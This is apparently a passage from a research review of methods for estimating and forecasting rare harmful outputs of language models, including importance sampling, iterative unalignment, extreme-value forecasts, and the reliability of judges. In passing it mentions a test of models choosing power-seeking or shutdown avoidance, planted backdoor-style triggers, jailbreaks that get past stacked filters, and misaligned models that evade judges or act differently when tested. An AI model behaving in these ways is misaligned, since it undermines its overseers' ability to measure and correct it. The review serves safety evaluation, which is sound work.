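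Most estimates from 1,000 answers per request agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 answers were enough for probabilities around 0.0001. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, which the researchers tested with 20 leading questions each. The reduction in samples was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

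The reference values are too rough to confirm much below that level. At h = 0.0001, 10,000 direct samples contain one harmful answer on average, which gives a relative error of about 100%. The researchers also excluded requests whose reference sample contained no harmful answer, which removed 82% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. This distorts the comparison for rare failures, because a request with h = 0.00001 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10^(−12) for Phi-4, and direct sampling cannot check them.

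The method requires access to the model's weights, and any errors the judge makes carry over into the estimates. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, with models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They suggest extending it to conversations by multiplying the importance weights across turns, but the tester would then need a realistic model of how users respond.

### Other estimators for a fixed prompt

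A Markov chain can search for rare answers without a separate proposal model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, cut an answer at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result according to a graded score φ(y). In the long run, the chain visits answers in proportion to

p(y) e^(−λφ(y))

where p(y) is the answer's original probability and λ controls how strongly the chain favours extreme scores. The researchers run chains at several values of λ and combine them to recover the original probabilities. They studied a story-writing model with eight million parameters, using readability and the log-probability of the story as scores.

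Yang and colleagues compared this approach with their own, iterative unalignment, on events whose probabilities they could measure precisely. Each event was GPT-2 Small using a particular token in its next ten tokens. The Markov chains gave an estimate 35% too low for a token with a probability of one in 87,000. They never produced the three rarer tokens, so those estimates were zero. Iterative unalignment was also 35% too low on the first token, but came within 36% on the other three, the rarest of which had a probability of about one in 70 million. Yang and colleagues did not tune the Markov chains for each event, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

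Iterative unalignment trains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often. It needs a signal that training can increase gradually, such as the average log-probability of the chosen token, but that doesn't have to match the failure exactly. A penalty at each token discourages the copy from departing too far from the original. Training strengthens this penalty when the importance weights become too uneven and relaxes it when they are steady.

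Yang and colleagues could check probabilities down to about one in a billion because the model computes the probability of the target token at every position, even if it then writes something else. For each sequence, adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the probability that it appears. About a million sequences gave reference values with errors of around 1%. This method cannot be used when a judge has to read the whole answer.

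After training, the method used 128 sequences per estimate. For 60 events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Direct sampling needed more than 800 times as much computation to get within a factor of ten, even counting the computation used for training. But training wastes computation when events are common. For three words in a given order, with a probability of 0.0026, the method took about 60 times as much computation as direct sampling.

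Twisted sequential sampling works on many partly written answers at once. It regularly copies the ones that a scoring function rates as most promising and drops others. When Yang and colleagues computed the score by looking two tokens ahead, the method was 0.87 times as efficient as direct sampling on ten rare tokens. Repeated copying had left too few different openings. A learned scoring function may do better, and Liu and colleagues compared such a version with their own method, which they call weighted ensembles, on the toxic-story test described earlier. They gave every method 14,336 samples. The last row is calculated from the formula for direct sampling:

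| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Estimates of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted sequential sampling | 0.0000137 | 0.0000431 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 0.0000167 | 0.0000372 | 10.9% |
| Best weighted ensemble | 0.0000129 | 0.0000200 | 2.9% |
| Direct sampling | 0.0000124 | 0.0000294 | 84% |

The first two methods nearly always found toxic stories, but their estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would have, presumably because a few stories had very large weights. Even the weighted ensemble's estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability being estimated. Liu and colleagues also tested three kinds of harmful request on Llama-3.1-8B, and the weighted ensemble gave the most accurate estimate for each. The harmful answers had probabilities between 0.0025 and 0.038, so 1,024 direct samples would have found some of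 each kind.

A simpler approach uses no weights. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the token scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe version, where α is the original model's share of the blend. They measure the rate of harmful answers at values of α where such answers are common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend it to α = 1. If the rate were 40% at α = 0.5 and 4% at α = 0.6, the line would give 0.000004 for the original model. If the decline stopped at α = 0.8, the true rate would be 0.0004, a hundred times higher.

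Pernice and Aranguri report that the straight line fits well in their data but may not fit elsewhere. They tested the method on prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts, and measured how well it ranked prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 100,000 attempts above those that produced none. The method ranked them better than importance sampling did, and as well as direct sampling did while using up to 30 times fewer answers. But the test measured only ranking, so it would not detect estimates that were all 100 times too high.

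| Method | What it needs | Rarest event with a usable check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal from a less safe version | Model weights and examples of harmful behaviour | 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers, 1 in 80,000 for toxic stories |
| Markov chain sampling | A graded score for whole answers | 1 in 87,000, for a chosen token |
| Weighted ensembles | Partly written answers, a graded score and, for the best results, activations | 1 in 80,000, for toxic stories |
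| Twisted sequential sampling | A score for partly written answers | 1 in 80,000, for toxic stories |
| Iterative unalignment | Model weights and a trainable signal related to the failure | 1 in a billion, for a chosen token |
| Extrapolation between two models | Token scores from the model and a less safe version | 1 in 100,000, for ranking prompts only |

The one-in-a-billion result is impressive, but it is for a chosen token, which is much easier to specify as a training target than harm. For harmful answers, the evidence only covers probabilities down to around one in 10,000.

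### When the proposal misses a kind of harm

Suppose a model can answer a certain prompt harmfully in two ways. It gives direct instructions with probability 0.00002 and puts the same information into a story with probability 0.00008, so h is 0.0001. The tester builds a proposal from examples of direct instructions. The proposal gives direct instructions half the time but produces the harmful story no more often than the original model does.

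In 1,000 answers from this proposal, about 500 contain direct instructions, each with a weight of 0.00002/0.5 = 0.00004. In 92% of repetitions, no harmful story appears among the 1,000 answers. The tester then estimates the probability as 500 × 0.00004/1,000 = 0.00002, a fifth of the true value, with an apparent relative error of only about 3%.

The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², would not reveal the problem. It falls when a few weights dominate, but here all 500 weights are equal, so it is 500, the best possible value. Yang and colleagues use a similar measure to control training, and they warn that it can't show whether the proposal covers answers that nobody has sampled. The failed Markov chains had a similar problem, since chains can pass a standard convergence test without ever reaching the rare event.

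Even a test with known answers can favour the wrong method if it measures squared relative error. An estimate that is too low can't have a squared relative error above 1, however rare the event is. For a probability of 10^(−10), direct sampling with 1,000 answers has an average squared relative error of about ten million, because it occasionally produces an enormous overestimate. A method that always returned zero would appear ten million times better. In a milder case, Yang and colleagues found that their largest apparent improvement came from an event whose probability they had consistently underestimated. They therefore measure errors on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate of zero has an infinite error.

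A proposal can also undersample outputs that newly count as harmful when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues tuned each method for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then lowered the threshold to 3 and reused the same samples. The true probability rose from 0.000044 to 0.00029. Twisted sequential sampling and Angell and colleagues' method both estimated about 0.00012, roughly 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The weighted ensembles were off by only 1% to 14%, because they always generate text from the original model.

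A broad training signal reduces the risk of leaving some kinds of harm out of the estimate. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data. Rewarding every delete command would also produce attempts made without those permissions, which waste samples but count as zero because they are harmless. Rewarding only one way of deleting data could leave the others out of the estimate. The tester therefore has to know the possible kinds of harm well enough to choose a signal that includes them all, which is difficult.

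### Extrapolating to the most dangerous prompts

A deployed model's failure probability P is the average of h(x) over all the prompts it receives. A few prompts with a high h can dominate this average, and a small test set will probably contain none of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, to estimate how dangerous the missing prompts are.

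They first convert each h into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln h)

which stretches out the differences between small probabilities. They then assume that the scores have the same kind of upper tail as a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard distributions in extreme-value theory. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the assumption is that for high scores

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

with a negative. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Let Q(n) be the value of h that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives

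−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the fitted line gives h = 0.000001 for the top 1 in 100 and h = 0.0001 for the top 1 in 1,000. The value of −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues at that rate:

| Share of prompts | −ln Q(n) | Value of h that they exceed |
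|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 0.0022 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 0.017 |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Averaging h over the whole forecast curve gives P of about 1.3 in a million. More than 90% of that comes from prompts rarer than 1 in 1,000, most of which the test set would have missed. At that rate, a million messages have about a 73% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

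### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 prompts per topic written by a language model. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they usually took h to be the probability of one prepared harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. They compared their method with a log-normal model fitted to all the test prompts instead of the top ten. These are the average errors, converted from a logarithmic scale into factors:

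| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest h among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts on which the key word's probability exceeds a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 500,000 messages | 19 | 330 |

The extreme-value method is clearly better, though a factor of 47 is still a large error. For the highest h, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very wrong. The average error fell from a factor of about 100 with 100 test prompts to about 22 with 1,000. The method underestimated the highest h 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model, so it errs on the cautious side more often.

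The forecasts did much better in a smaller test with real sampled answers. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per topic and counted how many contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest h were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The failures in this test were much more common, however, because 100 answers are rarely enough to detect a probability far below 1%.

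Another test used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 100,000 different system prompts assigning it roles such as a medical or sales assistant, then chose between two actions, one of which might involve seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Where no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of that choice's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the log-normal model. Multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model would do in a longer task.

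### What the tail assumption leaves out

The researchers justify the Gumbel tail partly by analogy with training, where a language model's errors tend to fall as a power of the amount of computation. Searching through more prompts for the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so the analogy makes the assumption plausible, but it doesn't prove it. The formula also implies that Q(n) approaches 1 as n grows, which means that some prompt produces a harmful answer almost every time. If the model's safeguards kept h below 0.01 for every prompt people send, the example's forecast for a million prompts would be at least six times too high.

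The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a jailbreak that works half the time, and the other prompts follow the curve in the example. The jailbreak adds 0.000005 to P, almost four times as much as all the other prompts together. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including a prompt that uses the jailbreak, and the ten highest scores among the other prompts contain no information about it.

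Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and they do not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets. They expect the forecasts to extend to billions of messages, but such a deployment would be millions of times larger than the test set, so unusual types of prompt would be much more likely to affect the result.

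### Forecasts from measured probabilities

Angell and colleagues make a more limited forecast that needs no assumption about the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts whose estimated h is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

If 1% of test prompts exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one new prompt will exceed it is 63% for 100 prompts and 95% for 300. To test such forecasts, the researchers pooled the 7,725 rewrites from their paraphrase experiment and randomly assigned 30% to a test set and 70% to a simulated deployment. The forecasts closely matched the deployment results at several thresholds.

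Almost all the new prompts in the simulated deployment, though, were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the test set. Each original request had 25 rewrites, and the chance that none of them were in the test set is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. The formula also gives a probability of zero for any threshold above the highest h in the test set, so it can't estimate the probability of prompts worse than those already measured.

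Angell and colleagues suggest replacing the prepared sentences in Jones and colleagues' method with their own estimates of h, so that the method could forecast harmful answers in any wording. With 500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the example would take 500,000 answers. Direct sampling would do better for a P of 1.3 in a million if the tester could send two million messages. It would produce about 2.6 harmful answers and give a relative error of about 60%. The combined method would save many more answers if P were one in a billion. But even in the example, the line depends on values of h between 0.000001 and 0.0001, below the range where Angell and colleagues could check their estimates.

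## How could such an estimate be checked, and what could it justify?

Researchers normally check an estimation method on a problem with a known answer. If a failure occurs once in a billion runs, measuring its probability by direct sampling with a 10% error would take about 100 billion runs, and a tester who could do that many wouldn't need the method. Researchers therefore use failures common enough to count, or artificial ones whose probability they can calculate another way. They then have to assume that the method works as well on rarer and more harmful failures.

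### How far the checks reach

| Study | Failure | Rarest estimate | Rarest useful check | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | A chosen next token | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | Gradients or activations |
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | A chosen next token | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | Activations |
| Yang and colleagues | Mostly chosen tokens in a short text | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | Weights |
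| Angell and colleagues | A harmful answer to one prompt | 1 in 200 billion | About 1 in 10,000 | Weights |
| Weighted ensembles | A toxic story | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 80,000 | Partly written answers, activations |
| SCARCE | A bypassed safeguard | About 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 20 attacks | Replies |
| OpenAI's simulated deployment | Misbehaviour in chat | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 100,000 | Replies, recorded conversations |
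| Kim and colleagues | A wrong majority answer in maths | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 6,000 | Replies |
| Eshra and colleagues | An overlong or repetitive reply | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 4,300 at best | Replies |

The checks at probabilities of one in a billion all concern chosen tokens, which are much easier to count than harmful replies. The gap is widest for Angell and colleagues, whose lowest estimate is about 20 million times smaller than the smallest probability they could check. They had to choose prompts that produce failures fairly often, because ordinary prompts would have given them nothing to compare their estimates with. Dorman and colleagues also took their reference values from direct sampling, so they could not verify the far tail of their distributions, as Yang and colleagues point out.

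A check can also make a method look more dependable than it would be in practice. Kim and colleagues calculated 99% confidence intervals from 100 separate sets of samples and reported only the settings at which 98 to 100 of the intervals contained the reference value. This is a sensible way to compare the efficiency of methods that work, but someone testing a new model has no reference value, so they can't tell which settings would have passed.

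Only OpenAI compared its estimates with what happened when people used the model. Jones and colleagues used a less direct check, comparing their forecasts with results from much larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

A tester could also plant a failure with a known probability, for example by training a copy of the model to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a phrase that occurs in one prompt in a million. If the estimate for this copy is zero, the estimator has failed the check. An estimator that passes might still miss a natural failure, particularly if the planted one is easier to find.

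### When the judge is wrong

All these checks take the judge's verdicts as correct. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. The tester then measures

R = sP + f(1 − P)

Suppose the true failure probability P is one in a million, and the judge catches every failure but also flags one in 10,000 safe replies (f = 0.0001). In 100 million replies, the judge flags about 100 real failures and about 10,000 safe replies. About 99% of the flagged replies are false alarms, and the estimate is about 100 times too high.

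The tester could solve the formula for P and subtract the false alarms, but would need an extremely precise value of f. A value 1% too high reduces the corrected estimate to zero, and one 1% too low doubles it. To get P to within 10%, the tester must know f to within 0.1%, and for that would have to observe about a million false alarms among ten billion replies known to be safe.

Having people read the 10,100 flagged replies is much easier. A second automatic judge could shorten the list. If it wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies and its errors were independent of the first judge's, about 100 false alarms would remain alongside the 100 real failures. But language models with similar training probably make some of the same mistakes, so more false alarms would remain in practice.

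Importance sampling changes how false alarms affect the estimate. Suppose a proposal for a single prompt produces harmful answers half the time, and the true probability of harm is again one in a million. Among 1,000 answers, about 500 are harmful, each with a weight of 0.000002, and if the judge flags only these, the estimate is correct. The other 500 are ordinary answers with weights of about 2. The judge has about a 5% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them, and one false alarm makes the estimate about 2,000 times too high. The tester can prevent this with little effort by reading the flagged answers with the largest weights.

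Current judges err far more often than once in 10,000 judgments, at least on difficult material. In its model card for Llama Guard 3, the judge that SCARCE used, Meta reports a false-positive rate of 4% on its own English test set. The rate on ordinary conversations is presumably lower, because test sets contain many borderline cases. Kim and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.0559% for how often GPT-5.2 Thinking violated policy on internal safety tests. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe reply in 2,000, the measured violation rate would be 0.05%, nearly as high, even for a model that never violated the policy.

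### Harms that the judge misses

Missed failures are harder to deal with, because the tester has no list of them to read. If the judge catches 60% of harmful replies, the estimate converges to 60% of the true probability, and extra samples only make the tester more confident in the wrong number. With P at one in a million, the judge would miss about four failures in every ten million replies. People would have to read about 7.5 million unflagged replies for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed failure.

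Comparing the failures found by two judges gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose that, after people remove the false alarms, judge A has found 60 failures and judge B has found 50, including 30 of A's. B therefore caught half of A's failures. If B also catches half of all failures, there are about 100 in total. The judges together found 80, so both missed about 20. This calculation assumes that the judges miss failures independently. If both overlook the same subtle kind of harm, the estimated total leaves it out.

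A tester can measure s directly on examples of known harm, such as replies from a deliberately unsafe model, but the result applies only to similar harms. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection. In that case, s could be close to zero for the failures that matter most.

### Why testing alone falls short

Engineers had a version of this argument in the early 1990s, when aircraft makers began to rely on software for flight control. The usual target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no test programme could show that software met this target. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is 340,000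 years on one machine and still 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They also rejected the popular shortcut of multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs. Suppose three teams write programs for the same task, and the system fails only if all three fail together. If each program fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are independent, the system fails once in a billion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that the failures are independent enough takes as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate. A developer who adds a safety filter to a language model can't just multiply their failure rates either, because one jailbreak may get past both.

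Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run of tests. If the tester starts out thinking that every value of P between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then after n runs without a failure, the chance that the next m runs are also clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After a million clean runs, the chance of another clean million is about 50%. The chance of 2.5 billion clean messages, roughly a day of ChatGPT use, is about one in 2,500.

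Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a conversation takes seconds and thousands can run at once. Three billion replies without a failure, enough to bound the failure rate at one in a billion, is little more than a day's traffic for ChatGPT. A developer could collect this evidence soon after release if it had a judge accurate enough to check so many replies. That is a reasonable way to learn about minor failures, but a catastrophe could happen while the evidence was still being collected. And if a model can detect tests and behaves differently in them, even an unlimited number of clean tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

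### Adding evidence from outside the tests

The main reply to these arguments is that testers rarely start from complete ignorance. They may know how the developers built the system or how similar systems performed, or they may have a proof that part of the system is correct. *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) combines test results with a prior degree of confidence that the software contains no faults.

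For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous fault, and then sees 500,000 runs without a failure. If a fault would cause a failure once in 100,000 runs, it would almost certainly have appeared, and the assessor's confidence should rise to 99.9%. If a fault would cause a failure only once in ten million runs, confidence should rise only to 90.4%. In that case, nearly all the confidence still comes from the original 90%.

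That 90% would be hard to justify for a language model. Nobody can inspect its weights and confirm that it has no dangerous fault, and a model that samples from its full set of token probabilities has some chance of producing almost any text, including harmful text. The assessor would have to argue instead that the probability of harmful text is too small to matter, which is what the tests were supposed to establish.

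Assessors who disagree about the starting beliefs can use Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method, which weights domains such as law and coding by their share of use. Called HIP-LLM, short for hierarchical imprecise probability, it works as follows:

1. Divide each domain into subdomains, such as basic programming and data science within coding.
2. Give each subdomain's success rate a prior distribution with mean μ and strength ν. Subdomains in the same domain share μ and ν, so results on one kind of coding task also affect the estimate for another.
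3. Choose ranges, instead of single values, for the numbers that describe the prior beliefs about μ and ν.
4. Update on the test results for many combinations within those ranges, and report the highest and lowest results.

The method can also give the probability that the model completes the next n tasks without a failure, which is how software engineers usually define reliability.

In a simplified example of a rare failure, an assessor who began with no opinion about P would expect a failure probability of about one in 100,000 after 100,000 clean tests. An assessor whose prior beliefs were worth ten million clean tests would expect about one in ten million. HIP-LLM would report the whole range, which would make it clear that the factor of 100 comes from the assessors' beliefs and not from the tests, but would not establish which belief is right.

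Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did not test HIP-LLM on rare failures. They used four existing benchmarks, on which GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded between 42% and 91% of the time, and a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%. Two of the six results published for HIP-LLM in the simulation must contain an error, because the medians lie below the 90% intervals that should contain them. The researchers also assume a perfect judge and leave imperfect ones to future work, so for rare failures, uncertainty about the judge would add to the range that HIP-LLM reports.

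### What each use requires

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on how a developer uses the estimate. The least demanding use is finding failures to fix, because a confirmed failure is useful even if its estimated probability is badly wrong. In one of Kim and colleagues' templates, about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio contained exactly one cup of water. In one example, the model converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, although the problem didn't call for it. Kim and colleagues suggest training on such cases. Eshra and colleagues similarly propose using the prompts that caused failures to improve the model, then estimating the same probability again. With importance sampling, the tester should also learn a new proposal after the fix, since the old one concentrates on failures that may no longer exist.

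Estimates can rank risks only if their errors are smaller than the differences between the risks. Forecasts that are usually within a factor of ten can distinguish a failure that occurs once in 1,000 messages from one that occurs once in ten million, but not two failures whose rates differ by a factor of three. Jones and colleagues compared forecasts in this way to decide how much computation to give each of several red-teaming models.

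Comparing two versions of a model needs more precision, though some errors cancel. If the judge misses 40% of harmful replies from both versions, the ratio between their failure rates is still correct. But false alarms distort the ratio. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, a version that fails once in 100,000 replies would appear only 9% worse than one that fails once in a million. The judge may also miss more of the new version's failures if they take an unfamiliar form, which would make the new version look safer than it is.

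Comparing models can work well when the judge is reliable, as it is for arithmetic. On Kim and colleagues' fish problems, the majority answer out of 16 was wrong 0.025% of the time for gpt-oss-20b, 0.033% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. All three models would score above 99.9% on an ordinary test, and on 10,000 problems each would fail only about three to six times, too few to tell them apart reliably.

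An absolute claim before release, such as "fewer than one harmful reply in a million messages", is the most demanding use because no errors cancel. Suppose a method estimates the probability at one in ten million. For tokens this rare, iterative unalignment was typically within a factor of about 15 in 95% of repetitions. If the estimate were too low by that factor, the judge detected only 60% of failures, and a change in usage made failures 2.5 times as common, the true probability would be about one in 160,000. That is about six times the claimed limit, even though no single error was unusual.

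Choosing a method that tends to overestimate the probability would help, but it could still underestimate it in some cases. Bousquet argues that certification authorities will want more than a proof that an estimate becomes accurate as the number of runs grows without limit. They need an upper bound that holds for a practical number of runs, ideally within a factor of ten of the true probability. He concluded in 2024 that obtaining suitable guarantees from surrogates was still hard, even for conventional engineering simulations.

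Holding a model back is much easier to justify than releasing it. If people confirm ten harmful replies to a random sample of a million messages, the failure probability on such messages is almost certainly above four in a million. Any harms the judge missed can only make that probability higher.
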